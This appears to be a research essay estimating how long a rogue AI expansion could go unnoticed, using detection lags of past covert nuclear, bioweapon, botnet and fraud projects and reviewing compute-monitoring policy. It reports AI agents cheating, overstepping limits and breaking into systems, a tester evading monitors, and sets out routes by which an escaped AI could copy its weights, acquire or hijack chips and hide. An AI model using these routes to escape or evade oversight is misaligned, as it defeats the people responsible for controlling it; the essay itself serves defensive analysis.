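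The most likely motive was to finish a task. Agents given hard tasks routinely cheated or overstepped their limits, and Wiblin points out that extra computing power would help them succeed. Agents with apparently impossible tasks led the attack on Hugging Face two months later, which fits this pattern. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agents that had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

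The companies' monitoring had caught many real instances of harmful behavior, but its quality varied. Rein got past Anthropic's existing monitors with modest effort. METR judged that the monitors would have caught him almost immediately if they had also been able to read his notes, as they can read a model's reasoning.

METR concluded that a minimal rogue deployment was plausible, but that agents could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. Rein estimated that if a model attempted serious sabotage, Anthropic would catch it within days, or at most weeks.

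These conclusions depend partly on what the companies were willing to share. Any of them could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and they could remove confidential details from the report. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor central. It stands by its conclusions but says later assessments should have clearer rules about disclosure.

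OpenAI's message boards offer a partial test of METR's conclusions, although they were not a rogue deployment because OpenAI had launched every agent that used them. The first board lasted nearly eight weeks, from 12 May until staff took the server offline on 5 July. That is longer than Rein's estimate would suggest, though he was considering a different company and a different kind of behavior. OpenAI began a serious investigation on 19 July and started shutting down the tests the same day, which supports METR's view that agents could not yet withstand a determined response.

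METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust in the months after its assessment. After OpenAI rebuilt its server and fixed the flaws it knew about, the agents found others and got back onto the internet two days later, which is some evidence for METR's view. METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

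## How reliably and how quickly the projects were found

Outsiders recognized some of these projects within days and took more than a decade to recognize others. In the table, a project counts as having reached its aim if it was already making money or doing its work when outsiders recognized it.

| Project | Scale | Start | Recognition | Lag | Main source of discovery | Recognized before it reached its aim? |
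|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimona, Israel | Large reactor and underground plutonium plant | October 1957 | December 1960 | 3 years | Visiting engineer | Yes |
| Iraq's electromagnetic enrichment | 27,000 people in the whole nuclear program | 1981 | June 1991 | 10 years | Inspectors and a defector, after a war | Yes |
| Natanz, Iran | More than 50,000 centrifuges planned | 2000 | Late 2001 to mid-2002 | 1 to 2½ years | Satellite images and purchase records | Yes |
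| Fordow, Iran | Space for 3,000 centrifuges | 2002 to 2007 | Early 2009 | 1 to 7 years | Satellite images and shared intelligence | Yes |
| Syria's reactor | One reactor | 2001 | 2007 | 6 years | Photographs from inside | Yes |
| Biopreparat, Soviet Union | 30,000 staff | 1973–74 | Late 1989 | 15 to 16 years | Defector | No |
| Illegal CFC-11 | 13,000 tonnes of extra emissions a year | November 2011 | November 2017 | 6 years | Air measurements | No |
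| Mining in China after the ban | About a fifth of world mining | June 2021 | December 2021 to May 2022 | 6 to 11 months | Reporters and mining-pool data | No |
| Typical Malaysian mine | 25 machines | Varies | Varies | 6 months to 2 years | Utility and police | No |
| AI chip smuggling to China | Hundreds of thousands of chips | October 2022 | By mid-2024 | Under 2 years | Reporters who contacted sellers | No |
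| Conficker | Millions of PCs | 21 November 2008 | 22 November 2008 | 1 day | Security researchers | Yes |
| Mirai | 600,000 devices | 1 August 2016 | 31 August 2016 | 30 days | Security researchers | Partly |
| Carna | 420,000 devices | March 2012 | March 2013 | 1 year | Its author's announcement | No |
| 911 S5 | 120,000 to 200,000 PCs at once | 2014 | June 2022 or earlier | Up to 8 years | University researchers | No |
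| Raptor Train | 60,000 active devices | May 2020 or mid-2021 | Mid-2023 | 2 to 3 years | Security company | No |
| AI agents' attack on Hugging Face | About 700 agents | 9 July 2026 | 13 July 2026 | 4 days | The victim's security alerts | No |
| Claude's break-in of January 2026 | One security test | January 2026 | August 2026 | 7 months | The developer's records | No |

All five nuclear projects became known before they had produced what others feared, compared with one or two of the other twelve projects. This is partly because a nuclear plant does nothing useful until it is finished, while a cryptocurrency mine earns money from its first day.

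Some of these lags depend heavily on the start date, which new evidence can change decades later. Declassified satellite images studied by CSIS, a Washington think tank, show construction of North Korea's nuclear research center at Yongbyon by July 1964, whereas many people believe the country's weapons program began in the late 1980s. Counting from 1964 would raise North Korea's lag from about nine years to 25, although a research center isn't necessarily a weapons program.

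### Can a large project stay hidden?

Larger projects do not seem to have been easier to detect. The projects with the most staff, Biopreparat and Iraq's nuclear program, took the longest to recognize. The botnets Carna and Mirai were similar in size, but outsiders learned of Carna after a year and of Mirai after a month. Describing his archival study in Good Authority, Bollfrass writes that collecting more information about large nuclear programs did not seem to make up for their complexity, and that intelligence services were more likely to misjudge programs that also produced nuclear energy.

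Larger projects are easier to detect when their size enlarges a trace that somebody is measuring. A utility is much more likely to notice 25 mining machines running on stolen power on a feeder line than ten, and satellite searches have worked for data centers above 10 megawatts but not below. Biopreparat, however, could add staff and fermenters that outsiders couldn't distinguish from vaccine production. AI research may be similarly hard to see. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) judges it harder to detect than its historical analogues, because only chips and data centers have a notable physical footprint and the research needs relatively few chips.

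### Satellites, and whether anyone was looking

Satellites were a main source for only two of the 17 projects in the table, and both were enrichment plants. For the two reactors, the decisive evidence came from a visitor in the case of Dimona and from photographs taken inside the building in the Syrian case. These cases give little support to the common belief, expressed in PBS's *Google satellite images reveal suspect nuclear reactors*, that intelligence agencies have long been able to detect suspect reactors around the world from satellite images.

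*Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (National Academies, 2005) says that satellites can easily identify existing nuclear weapon storage bunkers, which are distinctive, but that the main problem with undeclared stocks is knowing where to look. According to the National Security Archive, Soviet and Chinese nuclear sites were the most important targets of American aerial and satellite photography from 1960 to 1972. American analysts failed to warn that the Soviet Union would send missiles to Cuba in 1962, but they did identify them before the missiles were operational.

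Analysts can watch the right country and still miss a project that uses a method they don't expect. The CIA studied Iraq's nuclear intentions, and according to the Wilson Center it saw "no hard evidence" that Iraq was intent on acquiring a weapons capability. Its analysts were not expecting an enrichment method that the United States had abandoned decades earlier. Expectations probably also explain some of the difference between the two noisy botnets. Specialists were expecting a worm like Conficker, whereas fewer people were watching the cameras and video recorders that Mirai infected. These cases suggest that unfamiliar methods take longer to recognize, but there are only a few of them and they differ in other ways, so they can't show how much longer.

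The discoverer was often someone with another job, such as a consultant, an atmospheric chemist or a utility engineer. Company fraud shows a similar pattern. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. It found that employees, journalists and industry regulators were important in exposing them. Detection did not rely on investors, auditors or the federal securities regulator, although exposing fraud might seem to be their job.

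### Do many insiders mean an early leak?

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, gives a formula for how long a group can keep a secret. If each of N people has a chance p of exposing it in a year, the chance of exposure within t years is

L = 1 − exp(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N]).

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders exposed:

- The US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program involved up to 30,000 people and lasted six years.
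- The Tuskegee study, which withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis, involved up to 6,700 people and lasted 25 years.
- Unsound forensic work at the FBI involved up to 500 people and lasted six years after officials knew of the problem.

The resulting values of p run from about 4 in a million to 245 in a million.

Grimes concludes that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more quickly become untenable. The highest estimate of p, the chance per year that any one member exposes the secret, supports this conclusion, since it gives a group of 1,000 a 50 percent chance of being exposed within about three years. At the lowest estimate, reaching that chance takes 170 years. The case of Biopreparat doesn't settle which estimate is closer to the truth. A staff of 30,000 would have an 18 percent chance of keeping a secret for 15 years at the lowest estimate, and less than a one in a million chance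 at the highest.

Grimes counted whole workforces, including people who knew nothing, so his estimates of p are too low for those who did know. His sample also contains only secrets that came out, which makes the estimates too high for secrets in general.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) has a larger sample but the same limitation, because all 30 whistleblowers succeeded. At least 90 percent were insiders, and most worked for organizations with more than 10,000 employees. In the 19 cases where the wrongdoing was continuing and its end is known, it lasted a median of three years and a mean of about seven, with two cases lasting 26 and 38 years. Almost all the whistleblowers understood the general scope of the wrongdoing, and at least two-thirds reported it within a year of discovering it. Much of the delay therefore seems to occur before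 someone willing to report the wrongdoing discovers it, or after a first report that achieves nothing. Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organization.

Most of these cases were American, and Soviet scientists had far fewer people they could safely tell. A leak may also reach only one outside party. The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*. Spies inside it gave the Soviet Union information on atomic bomb design and enrichment, as *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* recounts, but the public learned of the project only in August 1945.

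### Why the known lags are too short

All these comparisons leave out projects that nobody has found. If h(u) is the hazard rate u years after a project starts, the chance that the project is still hidden after t years is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du).

The integral adds up the hazard over all the years so far. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* uses this formula for secrets, with a hazard that depends on how many people are involved at the time. If a building's hazard rate is 0.15 a year during four years of construction and 0.05 a year afterward, the total over ten years is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, which gives the site a 41 percent chance of still being hidden. Two-thirds of that total comes from the construction years.

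Now suppose that the hazard rate stays at one-eighth a year, which makes the true average lag 8 years, and that 100 projects all began 10 years ago. Outsiders will have found 1 − exp(−10/8), or 71 percent of them. The average lag of those 71 is

8 − 10 / (exp(10/8) − 1) ≈ 4.0 years,

which is half the true average. The other 29 will stay hidden for another eight years on average, so their mean lag will be 18 years, but none of them is on the list yet. The bias shrinks only slowly as time passes.

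| Years since the projects began | Share found | Average lag of those found |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 46% | 2.2 years |
| 10 | 71% | 4.0 years |
| 20 | 92% | 6.2 years |
| 40 | 99% | 7.7 years |

If the 100 projects had begun at a steady rate over the ten years instead of all at once, outsiders would have found only 43, with an average lag of 2.7 years.

*Regression Models for Right Truncated Data with Applications to AIDS Incubation Times* (Kalbfleisch and Lawless, 1991) describes the same bias in data on the delay between HIV infection and the onset of AIDS. Researchers learned of a case only when AIDS developed and then worked backward to date the infection, much as historians of covert projects start from the discovery.

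Statistical methods can correct for truncation, but they need many cases or strong assumptions. Even if the hazard rate were known to be constant, the 71 discoveries above would give a 95 percent confidence interval of about 5 to 24 years for the true average lag. With 15 discoveries, the interval would have no upper limit. If outsiders hardly ever found such projects, the few discoveries would be spread evenly across the ten years, with an average lag of 5 years. The average of 15 lags typically varies by about nine months through chance alone, so an observed average of 4.0 years could easily come from projects that almost always stay hidden.

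Without an assumption about the hazard rate, even a huge list of old projects with short lags would not be enough to conclude that long lags are rare. Seaman and colleagues point out that there could still be a separate group with much longer lags, such as COVID-19 patients whom ventilators keep alive for a long time. The equivalent here might be a finished plant with a small, loyal staff.

Truncation also makes different kinds of project look more alike, as *coxrt vignette*, a guide to software for such data, warns. Suppose noisy projects have a true average lag of 4 years and quiet ones 16, and all began ten years ago. The noisy ones on the list would have an average lag of 3.1 years and the quiet ones 4.5, so a lag that is really four times as long would look less than 50% longer. The recent botnets and AI incidents in the table may therefore differ from one another more than their recorded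 lags suggest.

### Counts that do not start from discoveries

An independent count can show how much a list of discoveries leaves out. The archive that Israel seized from Iran provided a count of sites. Atmospheric measurements of CFC-11 and bitcoin's mining difficulty gave only total quantities, which do not show how many separate operators there are.

A sudden increase in scrutiny can serve the same purpose. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen after the Enron scandal of 2001. Its former clients, about a fifth of large American public companies, had to find new auditors, and journalists and investors examined them closely. Suppose that this exposed older frauds at 30 of every 1,000 former clients, compared with 10 of every 1,000 other companies. If the two groups had been equally dishonest, ordinary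 scrutiny was catching at most a third of frauds. Dyck and colleagues' actual best estimate was 33 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. The true share is probably lower, since even the extra scrutiny must have missed some frauds.

Anthropic's search of its records after the Hugging Face attack was a similar but tiny experiment. It found four break-ins the company had not recognized before, too few to estimate what share of break-ins its normal monitoring missed.

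Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between samples, a method much like comparing the two lists of Conficker addresses. *A tip of the iceberg?* (Ormosi 2011) applied this method to companies that European authorities caught in price-fixing cartels between 1985 and 2005, using the companies caught more than once as the overlap. It estimated that authorities discovered less than a fifth of cartels. This too is an upper limit, because companies that were never caught are presumably harder to catch than repeat offenders.

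The method can go badly wrong when one group of observers tips off another. In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) show this for lists of drug users, where one service refers people to another. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem, because they learn of suspected secret sites mainly through tips from intelligence agencies.

For example, suppose a region has 40 secret sites. Intelligence agencies find 16 and inspectors independently find 10, with four sites on both lists. The estimated total is 16 × 10 / 4 = 40, which is correct. If the agencies then tell the inspectors about eight sites the inspectors had missed, the inspectors' list grows to 18 and the overlap to 12. The estimate falls to 16 × 18 / 12 = 24. The two groups still know of 22 sites between them, but they would now believe they had missed two instead of 18. *Performance of French medico-administrative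 databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three lists, so that researchers can check whether the lists depend on one another, but few covert projects have left even two.

### Which rates can be estimated

| What was counted | Independent evidence | Share that outsiders had found |
|---|---|---|
| Main sites of Iran's Amad Plan | Captured files | 35 to 60 percent |
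| Fraud at large American companies | Extra scrutiny of Arthur Andersen's clients | At most about 33 percent (24 to 45) |
| European price-fixing cartels | Companies caught repeatedly | Less than 20 percent |
| Addresses infected with Conficker | Overlap between two lists | About two-thirds |
| AI chips smuggled into China | Estimated sales by Chinese sellers | About 40 percent (12 to 100) |

These figures are the best available evidence on how reliably outsiders find hidden activity, and in most of them outsiders had missed a large share of that activity. But the figures measure different things, and the Iranian one comes from a single program.

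No comparable figure exists for the yearly chance of finding a secret nuclear plant, or for the share of such plants that are never found. The formula that Allison and Herzog assumed gives each secret attempt a single chance of being detected, so it cannot show how long detection would take. Estimates for hidden AI projects are weaker still. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the AI Futures Project writes that its team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain.

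Test cases with known start dates would give better numbers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests sting operations in which investigators pretend to recruit researchers or rent chips for a secret AI project, to catch people willing to take part. Investigators could also record what share of the people they approached reported the offer, and how quickly. The resulting rate would take into account the offers that went unreported.

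Until such data exist, it makes more sense to average the lags separately for each group of projects with similar traces than to average them all together. If the mines at 13,827 Malaysian premises took an average of one year to find and ten nuclear plants took an average of six, the combined average would be one year, to the nearest month. It would still be one year if the nuclear plants had taken twice as long.

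## Warning time before a rogue AI expansion

Recorded detection times differ so much between kinds of project that any estimate of the warning time for a rogue AI has to start with how it would get its computers. An AI outside human control could stay inside its developer's machines, rent computers, hijack them, work through a company or government, or have its own facilities built. The AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 involved small-scale versions of staying inside the developer's machines and hijacking computers. Nobody has yet seen an AI expand for long by any of these routes.

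| Route | Nearest past cases | How long those went unrecognized | Main limit on growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying inside its developer's machines | Opus 5's unauthorized requests, Claude's break-ins | 15 requests to 7 months | The developer's spare chips |
| Renting computers | 911 S5, front companies for smuggled chips | Under 2 years to 8 years | Income |
| Hijacking computers | Conficker, Mirai, Raptor Train | 1 day to 3 years | Poorly protected servers with AI chips |
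| Working through a company or state | Iraq's enrichment program, Biopreparat | 10 to 16 years | The partner's resources |
| Building facilities | Natanz, Fordow, secret cryptocurrency mines | 6 months to 7 years | Construction time and chip supply |

### What each route would require

An AI inside its developer's data centers already has fast chips and access to its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It could run extra copies on idle chips or disguise their work as ordinary research. But the developer can cut the power, so the AI could do this only while nobody notices.

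To escape a data center, an AI has to copy its weights out. A connection of one gigabyte a second can carry 5 terabytes, a plausible size for a large model's weights, in under an hour and a half. According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project's Plan A would restrict the connections of its monitored data centers so tightly that copying would take decades. Stretching the copying to 20 years would require a limit of about 8 kilobytes a second. Models that anyone can download are already outside such data centers. The models that broke into computers and copied themselves in the experiments for *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) were all publicly available, though the most capable models may need much more hardware.

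A 5-terabyte model would fill the memory of about 64 H100 GPUs, or eight ordinary AI servers. The servers would draw at least 64 kilowatts, slightly less than the average cryptocurrency mine that Malaysian police have raided.

An AI that rents its servers has to keep paying for them. Suppose it pays a month in advance and spends everything it earns on the next month's rent. If each chip earns m times what it costs, capacity doubles every

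D = 30 / log₂(m) days.

To double its rented chips every 30 days, a rogue AI would need each chip to earn twice its rent. If each earns 1.1 times its rent, doubling takes more than seven months. Stolen money could speed up the early stages, but total rent grows with the number of chips. The 911 S5 proxy network earned enough to rent about 1,000 H100s, but renting 100,000 at $2.50 per chip per hour would cost $2.2 billion a year.

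Hijacking computers can be much faster. The Mirai botnet, which hijacked cameras and routers, did much of its growing in a day. But an AI would want servers with AI chips, which are scarcer and whose owners have more reason to notice a hijacking.

An AI could also get people to acquire the computers openly. *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, an online essay, argues that a rogue AI's main competitor would be one that pretends to be loyal and makes a pact with the owner of a large AI company. Outsiders could see every data center the company built without knowing whose aims it served. The closest precedent is Biopreparat, because satellites photographed suspicious Soviet sites early on but the images could not show what the sites were for. A government might also run a stolen model without understanding its aims. The Institute for Progress (IFP) writes that AI companies cannot currently stop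 well-resourced, state-backed thieves from taking their models' weights.

Building new data centers is the slowest way for a rogue AI to expand. A large one usually takes 18 to 30 months to build, and its operator still has to obtain chips. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for the most advanced AI chips infeasible today because it would be too large and complex. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory these processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the processors' finest patterns.

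Robot factories, power plants and mines would leave many more traces than a data center. If an AI needed its own industry before it could resist people, it would have to go through a long, visible period of construction. It could skip much of that period if people had already built large numbers of robots and automated factories that it could take over.

### A model of the time available

Let S₀ be the AI's computing capacity when it begins to expand, and Sc the capacity at which it becomes dangerous. Capacity doubles every D days. L is the detection lag, and A is the number of days people need to stop the AI after recognizing it. If the lag does not depend on the AI's size, the time to spare is

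D × log₂(Sc/S₀) − L − A.

The first term is the length of the whole expansion. A hundredfold increase, say from 1,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, takes 199 days with a doubling time of 30 days. A two-week lag leaves 185 days of warning, before subtracting A. With a four-year lag there is no warning, because the AI would have become dangerous almost three and a half years before anyone recognized it.

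Alternatively, outsiders may notice the AI only when it reaches some size Sd. The time to spare is then

D × log₂(Sc/Sd) − A.

Recognition at one-tenth of the dangerous level leaves 100 days minus A. In this example, one-tenth is 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the size at which satellite searches can pick out an undisguised data center.

The table shows the days to spare for a hundredfold expansion if people need 30 days to act.

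| Doubling time | Whole expansion | Two-week lag | Six-month lag | Four-year lag | Recognized at one-tenth of Sc |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 47 days | 3 | None | None | None |
| 30 days | 199 days | 155 | None | None | 70 |
| 90 days | 598 days | 554 | 388 | None | 269 |
| 365 days | 2,425 days | 2,381 | 2,215 | 934 | 1,183 |

All these values are illustrative. Nobody knows how much computing power would make a rogue AI dangerous, and the amount also depends on what the AI can do with each chip. If the dangerous level is 10,000 H100-equivalents instead of 100,000, satellites that detect a site only once it reaches 10,000 give no warning.

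The response time A is also uncertain. In July 2026 OpenAI began stopping its tests within six hours of an alert, and took ten days to find and shut down the last model involved. Authorities needed at least nine months to cut off the Aisuru botnet after its first record-breaking attacks. During the response, the AI grows by a factor of 2^(A/D), where D is its doubling time. With a nine-month response and a 30-day doubling time, that factor is 512. An AI that began at one-hundredth of the dangerous level would pass that level before people could act, even if they recognized the AI on the first day.

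Doubling every 30 days would be very fast for anything that depends on AI chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's AI computing capacity would grow 2.25-fold a year, or double about every ten months. A rogue AI could double monthly only by taking a growing share of the world's chips, and it could not do so for long. If it had 100,000 H100-equivalents and kept doubling monthly, in less than eight months it would need more computing capacity than the whole world had at the end of 2025.

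Better methods could shorten the expansion by lowering the dangerous level. IFP says AI training efficiency may be improving at least tenfold a year. If the dangerous level fell at that rate, the hundredfold expansion would take 157 days instead of 199. The AI would benefit only if it obtained or invented the same improvements.

### If discovery is a matter of chance

The lag varies in practice, so a more informative measure is the chance of discovery before the last day on which people could still act. With D and A both at 30 days, that day is day 169. If the chance of discovery is the same every day and the average lag is one year, as it may be for Malaysian mines, outsiders have a 37 percent chance of finding the AI in time. With an average lag of six years, the chance is 7 percent.

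Splitting the computers among many sites can make the first discovery come sooner but leave most sites undetected. Suppose the AI starts with ten sites of 100 H100-equivalents each and opens new ones as it grows, and the average lag before detection is still one year for each site. Investigators would have an even chance of finding at least one site within 20 days. By day 169, they would have found about 58 sites, while about 500 were running.

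Someone would therefore almost certainly find part of the network early on, but a single site would look like one more illegal cryptocurrency mine or a small business with a lot of computers. To recognize the AI's involvement, someone would have to examine the machines, work out what they were running and connect them to other sites. Police who only seized and stored the hardware could raid 58 sites without learning that an AI was running them. The Malaysian miners were stealing power, so an AI that paid its electricity bills might go much longer than a year before anyone raided a site.

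If discovering any one site exposed the whole network, the chance of discovery would grow in proportion to the network's size. About half of the expected discoveries would then come during the last doubling, which would be too late if people needed a full doubling time to respond.

### Can anyone stop it from buying computers?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses the term "autonomous replication" for an AI's ability to copy itself and spread across computers without human help. The AI would need to earn money, obtain computers, install and maintain its copies, and adapt when people tried to stop it.

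METR's 2024 analysis found no decisive barrier to large-scale rogue replication. It suggested rogue AIs could earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year from email scams. They could then set up shell companies to get past sellers' identity checks, or buy graphics cards made for video games. METR also thought competent AIs could hide most of their computers by dividing them into many small clusters.

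Some critics accept that scams are hard to stop but think computer purchases are much easier to block. They add that a larger population of AIs is easier to detect, and that a rogue AI would have far fewer chips than the leading companies, whose models would improve faster. The companies might lose that advantage if governments slowed them down, but governments powerful enough to do that could probably restrict rogue AIs too.

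Defenders of the analysis reply that slowing a few large companies is easier than policing every sale. An AI could hire people to buy hardware in shops or run fake start-ups, and it could operate from the countries with the weakest rules. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips have no known owner, not counting gaming cards.

Much of this disagreement is about scale. People who expect rogue AIs to survive may expect them to acquire only a small share of the world's chips. The smuggling cases suggest that small purchases are hard to block. Acquiring 100,000 H100-equivalents would take an operation nearly as large as the alleged Supermicro scheme, which drew official suspicion but allegedly still moved tens of thousands of chips.

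### Hiding and growing at the same time

*Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* argues that an escaped AI has to hide, improve itself and gather resources, and that each task interferes with the others. Large training runs and purchases attract attention. An AI that stays quiet avoids this but falls behind other AI projects. It could alternate between hiding and growing, but in the model above every quiet month adds a month to the expansion.

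A reader objected that secret training runs are not difficult, and cited as evidence that the public knows no details of those at the AI start-ups SSI and Thinking Machines. The essay's writer replied that the companies' data center suppliers presumably know who their customers are. Both points are reasonable, but the start-ups conceal what they are training, not their existence or who runs them. A rogue AI would also have to conceal who was in charge. If it could pose convincingly as a secretive start-up, it would not need to hide its data centers, and could mostly grow without exposing itself.

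Copies of an AI might also become better at hiding without planning to. *The AI Risk Spectrum* points out that copies that evade detection, earn money more efficiently or resist interference would outlast the rest. The hazard rate would then fall as the careless copies disappeared. Investigators would catch those copies first, and could conclude from the short lags that detection was working well.

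### Mistaking one kind of project for another

Governments looking for a rogue AI would also be watching each other. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that the threat of sabotage could deter any state from seeking to dominate others with AI. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that this requires each side to know how far the other has got, and gives four reasons to doubt that it would:

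- Chips and data centers are unreliable measures of progress, because better algorithms can matter as much.
- A breakthrough could come faster than intelligence services can report it.
- The work is spread over many laboratories and sites.
- Spying can itself increase tension, and states may spread false information to appear less advanced than they are.

Its main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek had used less money and infrastructure than its American competitors. An observer could likewise count a rogue AI's chips correctly and still underestimate what it could do with them.

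The article also warns about false alarms. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was close to superintelligence, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. An unexplained data center could also be run by a rogue AI. That would probably call for a different response, because two governments that both feared the AI would have reason to cooperate against it, whereas sabotaging a rival's legitimate data center could start a conflict. Governments would need to know who was operating the site before deciding how to respond.

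### Why an AI might be harder to find

Human sources exposed several of the largest projects in the historical record, including Dimona and Biopreparat. An AI whose workforce consisted of its own copies would have no human staff who could defect. A developer can often read its model's reasoning, but loses that access once the model runs on somebody else's servers.

Losing these human sources could be especially damaging in the years when an AI might try to expand. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but fill the information environment with noise and disinformation, and that human sources will become more important as a result.

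A rogue AI would probably still need some people, for example to take deliveries, sign leases and repair machines. Each of them could report something odd, but few would need to know they were working for an AI. The Finnish company that made copper conductors for Iraq's enrichment program apparently never suspected what the conductors were for.

An AI could also work around the clock and run many copies of itself at once. The attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents and lasted five days. No state could have recruited and trained 700 hackers that quickly.

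### Why it might be easier to stop

A rogue AI would depend on hardware more than the operator of any past covert project did. The Soviet Union could add germ-weapons staff without buying anything unusual, but an AI can add copies only by getting more chips. Most chips for large models come through a handful of suppliers. If deliveries stopped, the AI would be limited to the chips it could take from existing users. A hundred thousand H100s would also draw at least 100 megawatts, although the AI could divide that load among a thousand buildings.

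Defenders also use AI, which helped catch both Claude Opus 5's unauthorized requests and the attack on Hugging Face. IFP proposes using AI to search computers continuously for the subtle traces that specialists now look for mainly after a break-in. It also proposes that internet, cloud, financial and security companies pool their data to follow AI-run attacks across thousands of targets, but the systems for doing so do not yet exist.

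Defenders' advantage over a rogue AI depends on which model goes rogue. IFP estimates that AI's abilities in cyberattack and defense double about every five months, and that openly available models trail the best ones by about eight months. If both figures hold, defenders with the newest models would have roughly three times the ability of a rogue openly available model, but little or no advantage over a rogue copy of the newest model.

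In the model, having few human accomplices lengthens the lag, and dependence on scarce chips lengthens the doubling time. The effect on doubling time is more reliable because it follows from how chips are made, while the effect on the lag depends on how many people the AI would need.

### Proposals for monitoring computing power

Koopmanschap and Barten sort the policies in eight proposals into three tasks: preventing misuse of supervised chips, bringing new chips under supervision, and finding hidden existing chips. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. This search also gets less attention than preventing misuse. But if every new chip came under supervision, inspectors would have to find the hidden ones only once.

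The lowest threshold among the eight proposals would subject any group of 16 H100s to monitoring. The 5-terabyte model above needs four times that many just to hold its weights, so in principle this threshold would cover even a single copy. However, the analysis leaves out gaming cards and ordinary processors, and METR considered gaming cards a realistic option for a rogue AI.

Governments have so far acted mainly against Chinese companies. In November 2026 the United States issued a rule on remote access to AI chips. *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* (Haslam, 2026) describes the rule as a response to companies renting abroad the chips they cannot import. According to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), data centers outside the United States now need a license to supply Chinese companies with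 more than 12 million points of processing performance. If these are the points that American export rules normally use, the limit is about 760 H100s. Operators already above it have until 17 February 2027 to comply.

Nvidia sellers reportedly refuse to supply companies that rent any capacity to Chinese firms (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). Faisal reports that Nvidia now asks the companies that rent out its chips for lists of their customers. A rogue AI posing as a European start-up would not break any rule about Chinese customers, but investigators would need these customer lists to find it, and somebody would have to check whether the customers are real.

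Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are, such as inspections, statements by companies or signals from the chips themselves. The American semiconductor industry's association called the requirements potentially infeasible, but a congressman who supports the bill says Nvidia privately told him it could meet them (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). In early December, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed a group of bills that would restrict chip sales to China, and committee members want to add them to the annual defense bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

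*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticizes the version that a House committee passed in March for allowing "periodic" inspections, which an operator could prepare for, and for giving the government up to a year to begin requiring the security measures. Rehman has no legal training, but the American visits to Dimona support the first objection, because the staff there had time to prepare. The requirement Rehman quotes also covers only chips that are exported or moved within foreign countries. A location check cannot reveal who is using a chip, so it would do little against an AI that rented or hijacked servers in approved places.

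If a rogue AI stayed with its developer, the relevant records for detecting it would be the developer's own. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company log every task its chips perform, so that auditors can account for all its computing time. The logs are meant to verify an agreed slowdown, but they could also expose unauthorized copies of an AI. Dean and Larsen argue that extra checks could limit the error to about 6 percent even if companies tried to cheat. At a company with a million H100-equivalents, that error could still leave 60,000 unaccounted for.

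IFP wants American intelligence agencies to track large concentrations of chips in rival countries, using satellites, intercepted communications, human sources and records of chip sales. It also wants the government to keep a registry of who owns AI chips. Tools that verify what chips are doing without revealing a company's secrets are still at an early stage. IFP reports that, by optimistic counts, only about 50 people in the world are working on them.
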